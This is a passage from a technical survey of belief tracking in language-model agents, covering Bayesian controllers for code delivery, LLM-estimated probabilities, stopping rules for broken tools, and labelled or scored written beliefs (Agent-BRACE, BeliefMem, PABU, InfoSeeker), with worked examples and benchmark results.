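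In their main example, an assistant has written some code, and *Y* is 1 if the code will pass its tests and 0 if it won't. The controller can consult various agents, and each message *z* from agent *i* updates the belief *r*:

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r_{\text{old}}(y)\; p_i(z \mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

This is the correction step of the Bayes filter with an added exponent, *α*. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary update, and a smaller one reduces the message's influence.

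The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the code has a 50% chance of working. Delivering working code earns 10 points, delivering broken code loses 20, and handing the task to a programmer earns 0. Running the full tests costs 3 points and settles the matter. If *p* is the probability that the code works, the options are worth

$$\text{deliver: } 30p - 20, \qquad \text{test: } 10p - 3, \qquad \text{hand over: } 0$$

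The controller should hand over the task when *p* is below 0.30, run the tests when *p* is between 0.30 and 0.85, and deliver the code untested when *p* is above 0.85. When *p* is 0.5, testing is worth 2 points.

The controller can also ask a reviewing agent, for a deduction of only 0.2 points. The reviewer approves 90% of working code and 30% of broken code. Approval therefore triples the odds that the code works and raises *p* to 0.75, which makes the tests worth running. A warning lowers *p* to 0.125, and the controller hands over the task. Asking for a review first yields 2.5 points on average after the deduction, compared with 2 for testing at once.

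Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning the observation model from past tasks. If half of all code passed its tests and 75% of approved code did, approval is 1.5 times as common among working code as among all code, and 0.5 times as common among broken code. Dividing 1.5 by 0.5 gives the same factor of three. A controller could also ask a language model how likely its code is to work, but they warn that these answers can be systematically overconfident, so the controller has to calibrate them against outcomes.

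Calculating the full value of information means considering every later call as well, which can take too much computation. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore accept approximations that look only one step ahead. An agent using one of these can stop gathering evidence too soon, as in the tiger problem.

A controller can also keep a belief about how well each agent performs and carry it from one task to the next. Suppose one agent has solved 45 of 50 database tasks and a new one has solved both of the two it has tried. Two successes are weak evidence, so the controller might send most database tasks to the established agent and occasionally try the new one. As results come in, it learns which agent to prefer for each kind of work.

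### When two reports share a source

This design is weak because it assumes that each message is new evidence. In the code example, suppose the first reviewer approves and the controller consults a second reviewer with the same accuracy. If their errors are independent, a second approval raises the odds from 3 to 9 and *p* from 0.75 to 0.90. The controller then delivers the code untested, for an expected gain of 7 points.

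But if both reviewers use the same language model with the same prompt and always agree, the second approval adds no information. The code still has only a 75% chance of working, so delivering it untested is worth 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 for testing it. If the controller treated five such approvals as independent, its belief would reach 99.6%, but a quarter of the code it approved would still be broken. In practice, two reviewers usually share some of their errors, so the right belief after two approvals lies between 75% and 90%.

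Papamarkou and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- **Tempering** uses the exponent *α*. With an exponent of 0.5 for each reviewer, two approvals multiply the odds by √3 × √3 = 3, which is right if they always agree. If they are in fact independent, the belief stays at 0.75 when it should be 0.90, and the controller pays for a test it doesn't need.
- **Recalibration** compares beliefs with results. If only 75 of 100 pieces of code with two approvals work, the controller should replace its 90% with 75%.
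- **Modelling the dependence** adds the shared cause to the hidden state, so the controller can recognise that both reviewers may be making the same mistake.
- **Escalation** passes the decision to a person when the belief rests on doubtful evidence.

Tempering and recalibration both depend on someone eventually learning whether the code worked. Tests make that easy, but it is much harder to learn whether agents' advice on policy worked.

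### Objections to a Bayesian controller

One alternative is to make the language models themselves Bayesian, so that they represent uncertainty about their parameters. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that this has required too much computation at the scale of current models. Even if it succeeded, a system would still have to weigh its uncertainty about a task against the downsides of each action.

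Another view is that good prompts and simple workflows are already enough. The position paper concedes that these methods are effective, especially when a task is short and mistakes are easy to correct, and that there is little evidence that an explicit belief would improve them. It predicts that the case for a controller will grow stronger as tasks get longer, more is at stake and more tools share sources, but it includes no experiments to support this.

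A third objection is that agents should cope with uncertainty through methods that need no explicit belief, such as reinforcement learning or planning for the worst case. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that a belief is most useful when a system must weigh the resources needed to gather more evidence against the risk of acting now, or decide when to call in a person. In the code example, a single probability can determine whether to deliver, test or hand over, but applying thresholds to an inaccurate probability can lead to the wrong choice.

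### Language models that supply the probabilities

For many tasks nobody can write down the observation model by hand. No table gives the probability of a particular news report in a financial crisis, for instance. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a language model to fill this gap. Each day the model reads market information and assigns a probability *q*(*s*) to each of four states: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. A filter then combines these figures with its own prediction from the day before:

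$$b(s) \propto q(s)^{\eta}\; \bar b(s)$$

The exponent *η* determines how much weight the language model's estimate receives. Suppose there were only two states, calm and crisis, and the filter predicted a 10% chance of crisis while the language model gave 80%. The belief in a crisis would rise to 31% with *η* at 1, and to 18% with *η* at 0.5. A lower *η* also limits how far the belief can shift when the language model reads much of the same news on two successive days.

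The language model isn't allowed to trade. A fixed formula turns the belief into a position in a fund that tracks the US stock market. In Dixon's test, the system earned 4.4% a year. Dixon doesn't compare it with the same language model without a filter, so the result can't show whether the filter helped. The method includes a Brier score to check calibration, but Dixon doesn't report one in the results.

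Amin (2026), in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, asks language models for a different probability from most systems, which ask how likely a job applicant is to be qualified, given a résumé. The answer to that question includes the model's assumption about how common qualified applicants are. Amin suggests this might be around 50%, based on online discussions of hiring, when the real figure for software jobs is 5% to 10%. If a model that assumes 50% gives an applicant an 80% chance, the résumé has multiplied the odds by four. In an applicant pool where 5% are qualified, multiplying the odds by four gives the correct probability of 17%.

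Amin therefore asks how likely the résumé would be for each level of applicant, combines the answers from five language models, and applies Bayes' rule with a stated base rate. The system can then work out whether a phone call is worth making. Amin puts the loss from a hiring mistake at $40,000, a wasted interview at $2,500 and a phone call at $150. Suppose rejecting a qualified applicant loses the full $40,000, and the call gives the right answer 80% of the time. For an applicant with a 6% chance of being qualified, the call reduces the expected loss from $2,350 to $1,100, including the $150 for the call. For an applicant with a 50% chance, the company should interview whatever the call's result, so the call isn't worth making.

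In a test with 1,000 résumés, Amin reports total costs 34% lower than with the best single language model. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the savings depend on the assumed costs. The five models may also make the same errors, since developers train them on much of the same text, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Measured results for tools and stopping rules

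*Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026), by Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, turns the code-testing example into working software. One of its controllers plans one step ahead, and the other plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Both decide whether to consult another critic, run the more resource-intensive verifier, write new code or stop. The researchers tested the approach with six code-writing models on nine benchmarks and found that its value depended on verification. The code-testing example suggests why. If the full tests used no resources, the controller would always run them, whatever its belief.

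Agents without such a controller often call tools needlessly. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that four of the seven models it tested made redundant calls and performed worse. The value of a call is hard to measure because, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out, a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, not both. *ToolGate* therefore trains a separate gate to predict which calls will be decisive.

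A language model's activations may already contain the information needed to decide whether to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) extracts this information with a linear readout, then inserts a sentence that steers the model towards or away from the call. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied what agents do when a search tool stops working. They gave agents questions and a budget of eight actions, and replaced some or all of the search results with irrelevant text. The models whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it stopped to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right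 on 114.

A calculation shows why five useless results should be enough. Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of being broken, a broken tool returns useless text 98% of the time, and a working tool does so 50% of the time. After one useless result, the chance that the tool is broken is 18%. After five in a row, it is 76%.

Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of getting agents to stop. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six conditions that ranged from a working tool to one that never worked.

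| Model | No change | Stopping rule in the prompt | Budget in the prompt | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

The enforced rule forces the agent to answer after five consecutive results it judged useless. The rule works without calculating a probability, much like the counter that solves the tiger problem. Writing the same rule into the prompt was much less effective. Even showing the three smaller models a running count of their useless results did not make them stop.

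Telling the models their budget helped about as much as enforcing the rule, and helped Qwen2.5-7B more, but the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many calls to the broken tool, without succeeding more often. Under the enforced rule, they stopped at the same point with either budget. Of the seven models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence without any prompting.

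## Language-model agents that write down their beliefs in words

A separate program can update an agent's belief only if someone has listed the possible states and supplied the probabilities. Nobody has such a list for an agent exploring an unfamiliar house or website. The language model can instead write its belief in ordinary words and revise it after each observation. This also keeps the prompt short, because the model reads its latest notes instead of a transcript that grows at every step.

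The simplest notes are a running summary. Suppose an agent in a text adventure is looking for a key and writes, "The north door leads to the garden, and the key is in the kitchen drawer." It has seen the garden but only guessed that the key is in the drawer. The summary is a point estimate, since it gives one location for the key without recording any uncertainty. At the next step the agent no longer has the transcript, so it can't tell the guess from the observation.

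Nothing in English requires this, since the agent could have written that the key is "probably" in the drawer. But Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, argue that free-form summaries reduce the belief to the single likeliest state. In their method, the model writes separate claims and gives each one a certainty label:

- It is *confirmed* that the north door leads to the garden.
- The key is *probably* in the kitchen drawer.
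- It is *possible* that the key is in the bedroom chest.

If the drawer is empty, the agent still has the chest on its list. But the labels, like any factored belief, don't record how the claims depend on one another, so the model has to infer that an empty drawer makes the chest more likely.

### How Agent-BRACE updates a belief

Agent-BRACE divides the work between two copies of the same small language model. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, then writes an updated belief. The action model reads the goal, that belief and the latest observation, then chooses an action. Neither reads the full transcript. The prompt tells the belief model to write no plans, and to use one of seven labels for each claim:

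| Label | When the prompt says to use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing since contradicts it |
| Probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it |
| Possible | The agent has not visited, but the context gives some reason to believe it |
| Unlikely | The agent has visited nearby rooms and found no support for it |
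| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| Unknown | There is no evidence |

One example in the paper comes from a cooking game. The agent is in a pantry with an empty shelf and a closed door to the south, and it opens the door.

| Claim | Before opening the door | After opening it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the pantry | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| There is an exit to the south | Possible | Confirmed |
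| The door is open | Not listed | Confirmed |
| There is a shelf in the pantry | Probable | Probable |
| The shelf has something on it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Location of the cookbook | Unknown | Unknown |

The update is correct about the door and doesn't include a made-up location for the cookbook. But "probable" and "unknown" are both too cautious for the shelf, because the agent had already learned from the game that the shelf was there and empty.

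Labels are also coarser than probabilities. In the tiger problem, leads of two and three growls give beliefs of 0.970 and 0.9945, but a model would probably call both "almost certain" and so couldn't use the label to decide when to stop listening. A contrary growl should lower the belief to 0.85 in the first case and 0.970 in the second, but a belief model that reads only the old label can't distinguish the two cases. The prompt also has the model replace any claim that a new observation contradicts. That suits text games, whose observations are accurate, but not a sensor that is wrong 15% of the time.

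### Training the belief model

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model to imitate examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The action model earned 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The belief model earned

$$R = r_{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{tracking}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{success}})$$

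The format term is zero if the belief breaks the required layout, which cancels the rest of the reward. The success term rewards beliefs in games that the agent goes on to win. The others work as follows:

- **Tracking** is the share of new facts that the model recorded, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date. If an observation contains four new facts, the model records three, and one of its ten claims is out of date, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
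- **Correctness** compares each claim with the true state of the game. A true claim with a suitable label scores 1, a true claim with a badly chosen label scores 0.5, and a false claim scores 0. The term is the average over all the claims that can be checked.
- **Diversity** is highest when the model spreads its claims evenly over the seven labels.

Another language model judges tracking and correctness. It is told to count a false claim as incorrect whatever its label, so the belief model gets no credit for calling a false claim "doubtful". This discourages keeping alternatives open. Suppose the key has a 70% chance of being in the drawer and a 30% chance of being in the chest. Listing both places with suitable labels scores 0.5, because one claim is always false, while listing only the drawer scores 0.7 on average. The Brier score doesn't reward a forecaster for dropping the less likely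 possibility. The diversity term encourages keeping alternatives, but it rewards varied labels even when the agent has seen everything and should be certain.

### Results on text games

The researchers trained the agents only on Quest, a game of finding objects and unlocking doors, then tested them on 200 harder Quest games, 200 treasure hunts in a maze and 200 cooking games. Training games lasted at most 15 steps and test games at most 100. The base models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 3 and 4 billion parameters.

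The simplest competing trained method took the whole transcript as input and learned to output actions directly. Another was the method proposed in *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which tracks an agent's progress through a task without stating how certain it is.

| Base model and method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained on actions only | 56.0% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 58.3% | 38.2 |
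| 3B, PABU | 73.0% | 72.5% | 33.0% | 59.5% | 48.2 |
| 3B, Agent-BRACE | 78.5% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 72.8% | 43.3 |
| 4B, trained on actions only | 74.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 29.8 |
| 4B, PABU | 82.2% | 73.5% | 32.5% | 62.7% | 47.3 |
| 4B, Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 35.0 |

Agent-BRACE had the highest average with both models, but it took more steps than the plain rival. With the 4B model, it scored 69.0% on cooking, below the plain rival's 75.5% and no better than the 69.5% the same model scored without any training. Results varied by only about a point across three runs, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap with the plain rival on cooking. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, Agent-BRACE succeeded 30.7% of the time and the plain rival 27.9%, with about twice as many steps.

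Within a Quest game, the belief's Brier score (the one-term version, where lower is better) fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14. Singh and colleagues present this as improving calibration, but the final score was still worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

Some of this comes from how they turned labels into numbers. They counted "unknown" as a probability of 0, although the prompt defines it as having no evidence. Claims with that label were true 68% of the time in the early steps, so their Brier score was 0.68. Treating "unknown" as 50% would have given 0.25. The share of "confirmed" claims also rose from 21% to 52%, and at least 95% of those were true. That alone would have improved the average score, even if the model had become no better at judging what it hadn't seen.

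### What the labels contribute

Agent-BRACE differs from the plain rival in its labels, shorter prompt, second model, and extra rewards, one of which depends on the true state of the game. Singh and colleagues removed some of these in turn.

| Version | Average success, 3B | Average success, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
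| Belief model rewarded only for winning | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| No reinforcement learning for the belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| No reinforcement learning, and a summary in place of labelled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |

A shorter prompt is not enough, since the version with a summary also kept its prompt short and did much worse than the plain agent that read the whole transcript.

The paper reports a gap of about 34 points between the summary version and the full method, but the summary version also lacked the belief model's reinforcement learning. Comparing the summary version with the untrained version that still wrote labelled claims gives a fairer estimate of the format's effect, 11 or 12 points. This estimate combines the effects of labelling the claims and separating facts into a list. Training the belief model adds about 22 more points.

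The comparison between seven labels and two comes closest to isolating the effect of degrees of certainty. Using seven labels instead of two added 4.5 points with the 3B model and 14 points with the 4B model. On cooking, the 3B model did about equally well with either set.

The results also depend on extra supervision. Removing tracking and correctness, the two rewards that another language model judges, lowered the 4B average to 75.3%, only 1.3 points above the plain rival. Removing the imitation examples and the game-specific prompt instead lowered it to 69.3%, below the rival. Yet without the judge's rewards, success on cooking rose to 82.0%, the best result for that task, possibly because those rewards favour a complete and accurate description, which cooking may not require.

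### Memories that keep competing conclusions

An agent that works over many sessions needs notes that persist between them. If a web service times out three times and the agent stores "the service is down", it will avoid the service and never make the call that would show the note to be wrong. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several conclusions about the same matter, such as "down" and "temporarily overloaded", each with a score.

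A language model reads each new observation and estimates how strongly it supports a conclusion, from 0 to 1. If *p* is the old score and Δ the strength of support, the new score is

$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

New conclusions start with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Support raises the score; for example, a conclusion at 0.7 that receives support of 0.6 rises to 0.88. A conclusion's score drops to 0.25 when an observation supports a rival conclusion.

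Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The scores of rival conclusions can add up to more than 1, and the fixed drop to 0.25 discards the weight of earlier evidence. In the tiger problem, three growls on the left and then one on the right should leave a belief of 0.970 in the left. If each growl counts as support of 0.85, BeliefMem's rule gives the left 0.25 and the right 0.85. Whichever conclusion the latest observation supports gets the highest score. But the agent still sees the alternative when it next consults its notes, which it would not with a memory that stores a single conclusion.

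BeliefMem succeeded on 59.9% of 274 ALFWorld tasks, using an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and notes drawn from 1,500 recorded expert runs. The best rival memory system, ReadAgent, reached 54.0% with notes from 3,000 runs, and the success rate with no memory was 22.4%. BeliefMem's lead over ReadAgent did not hold for every number of runs. With 3,000 it reached 58.7%, but with 1,000 or 2,000 it reached only about 53%, slightly below ReadAgent's 54.0%.

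On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 with GPT-4o mini on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Mem0, a widely used memory system, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but its developers had reported 41.0.

### Tracking progress without probabilities

The method in *PABU* keeps a compact belief with no measure of certainty at all. Jiang and colleagues write that it is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. Besides the user's request and the latest observation, the belief contains:

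- the current stage of the task, such as "find the milk";
- the actions the agent has already tried in this stage;
- the actions now available;
- a few earlier observations that the model chose to keep.

The list of attempts partly serves as a belief, because it records which possibilities the agent has ruled out. If the agent has opened two cupboards without finding the milk, it can use the list to move on to a third. But the list gives it no basis for choosing among the remaining cupboards. And if the model wrongly decides that a stage is complete, the belief doesn't record how doubtful that decision was.

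The researchers trained the model using recordings of successful runs. A language model marked the actions that were essential to each run's success, described the progress each one made, and noted which observations the agent would need later. Where the recorded agent had wasted a step, the training example used the next useful action instead.

PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments in the AgentGym benchmark, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier system trained on the same recordings. The 23.9% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain. PABU was ahead in six of the eight environments. It averaged 9.5 steps per task, while AgentEvol, another earlier system, averaged 13.0. PABU still completed 78.2% of tasks with Llama 2, the older model behind AgentEvol, so the choice of base model doesn't explain the gain.

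Most of PABU's improvement on ALFWorld came from better training data, which added 36 percentage points to the success rate, while the compact belief added 5.5. A 1-billion-parameter model that read the full transcript succeeded 48.5% of the time. Training it only on the useful actions raised this to 80.5%, and substituting useful actions for wasted ones raised it to 84.5%. Replacing the transcript with PABU's belief then raised it to 90.0% and halved the amount of text the model had to read.

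PABU did poorly on cooking in tests by Singh and colleagues, who suggest that its design assumes steady progress through a task, while a recipe has several parts that don't follow a single sequence. This may be a limit of the design, but these agents had trained only on Quest and had never seen the stages of a recipe.

### Belief inertia

An agent that writes down a belief may still fail to correct it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that goes to a table, reads that a knife is there, and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. They found that ignoring an observation in this way was a leading cause of failure on ALFWorld.

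To find out what the agent believed, they stopped it at several points and added a yes-or-no question to its transcript, such as whether there was a knife on the table. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no":

$$\beta = \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\bigr]$$

Here *ℓ* is the model's raw score for an answer, *q* is the question and *h* is the transcript. The second bracket uses an empty transcript to remove any general tendency to answer that question one way. In a check on 100 cases, the answers agreed with the agent's next written reasoning at least 92% of the time.

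The researchers then collected 100 cases in which a trained agent had ignored an observation. Before acting, the agent favoured neither outcome. After acting but before seeing the result, it formed a strong and wrong expectation. The result moved this belief slightly towards the truth but not far enough to change the answer, a pattern the researchers call belief inertia.

A Bayes filter would have changed the belief much more. If an agent gives a knife a 5% chance of being on the table, and the description it receives is 1,000 times more probable when there is a knife, the belief should rise to 98%. The museum robot RHINO had a related problem when its entropy filter discarded readings that conflicted with its belief. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent had already ignored the evidence, so these cases show that the wrong belief formed before the observation arrived, but not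 how often agents ignore evidence.

When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which included the important observation, the same error still appeared in 95% of the cases, so a long transcript was not the main cause. When they added a description of the true state to the prompt, the agents answered correctly and completed more tasks.

Before each action, the Estimate–Verify–Update method has the agent write what it expected its last action to do, how that compares with what it observed, and its new belief. The order resembles the prediction and correction steps of a Bayes filter, but the belief is a short description with no certainty labels. The estimate is also not a true prediction, because the model already has the observation in its prompt when it writes the estimate.

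Even so, the method raised success in every comparison across three household and science benchmarks. Small models trained to use it gained 10.4 percentage points on average. For example, a 3B model's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. In the 100 difficult cases, the agent's belief became correct, and most of the change came in the final step, when it wrote the new belief. In a separate test, the method scored 49.8%, compared with 46.3% for telling the agent to reflect several times, and used slightly less text.

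Keeping rival conclusions can also make it easier for an agent to recover from error. Liao and colleagues planted 102 false conclusions in BeliefMem's notes, then supplied a mix of correct and misleading observations. After ten updates, the correct conclusion had overtaken the false one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored a single conclusion.

### Gathering information before planning

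An agent may also fail because no observation has yet tested its assumptions. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller adds an unknown offset to every command. An arm sent to position (3, 2) might end up at (4, 2). A planner that assumes the controller is accurate will keep sending the arm to the wrong place. One test command reveals the offset, and the planner can then command (2, 2) to reach (3, 2).

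Their system, InfoSeeker, plans such tests explicitly. In each round, the language model proposes actions to check its assumptions and carries them out. It then summarises what it learned, writes a plan for the task and tries it. If the plan fails, the next round begins with new tests. This is a version of dual control in words, and the test command serves the same purpose as the small test move made by the cart with unknown motor wiring.

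Fang and Ke built a set of tasks with hidden faults and compared InfoSeeker with several other planners, including two versions of LLM3, which revises its plan after a failure. The table shows the best of these other planners in each case.

| Task with a hidden fault | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best rival | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with an offset | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
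| Mobile robot with reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Paint tubes with wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The 74-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from one task with one model, the robot arm with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task was 10 points. On the task with several stacks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best rival with both models, and much worse with GPT-4o. When there were no hidden faults, it did about as well as the best rivals.

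Telling the other planners that their assumptions might be wrong helped only a little. On the single-stack task, LLM3's success rate rose from at most 6% to 12% with Gemini, while InfoSeeker reached 62%. An agent told that it may be wrong can therefore still fail to look for the missing information. InfoSeeker used some of its steps on tests, but with one minute per attempt it still solved 98% of the single-stack tasks, compared with 62% for the best version of LLM3.

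### Stronger models

None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026. The strongest recent model tested was DeepSeek V3.2, from late 2025, which Wang and colleagues used without extra training. Estimate–Verify–Update raised its success by about 3.3 points on average. The gain was between 5 and 6 points when the model otherwise chose actions without reasoning, but only about 1.9 when it already reasoned before each action. Models that reason at length by default may therefore gain less.

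Agent-BRACE's lead over the plain rival also shrank, from 14.5 points with the 3B model to 5.3 with the newer 4B model, but two small models are too few to establish a trend. In the earlier experiment with broken search tools, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, stopped partly because of the evidence, which suggests that some newer models need less help. But longer tasks could make a written belief more useful again. Wang and colleagues found that their method's relative advantage grew with the number of steps in a task, though they measured this only with small trained models.

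### Does stated certainty affect what the agent does?

An agent may write "probably" and then act as it would have without the word. BeliefMem provides the most direct evidence that written uncertainty can affect what an agent does. Liao and colleagues left all the competing conclusions in the notes but hid their scores. Success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 51.8%, and performance on LoCoMo fell from 42.4 to 28.5. The agents therefore used the scores, but perhaps only to see which conclusion ranked highest, without treating 0.7 differently from 0.95.

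Success on ALFWorld fell much further, to 28.7%, when the memory stored only the leading conclusion, so keeping the alternatives mattered more there than stating how likely each one was. On LoCoMo the likelihood scores mattered more, since keeping only one conclusion lowered the result from 28.5 to 22.6.

In the search-tool experiment, by contrast, the models correctly judged the results useless but kept searching, so their stated judgment had little effect on their actions. Agent-BRACE's action model relies more on the written belief because it has no transcript to use instead, but it could still use the claims and ignore their labels. To test this, a researcher could change one label from "possible" to "confirmed" without changing the claim, and see whether the agent still checks before acting. A designer can also enforce the labels in software, by blocking an irreversible action until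 the claim it depends on is labeled "confirmed".
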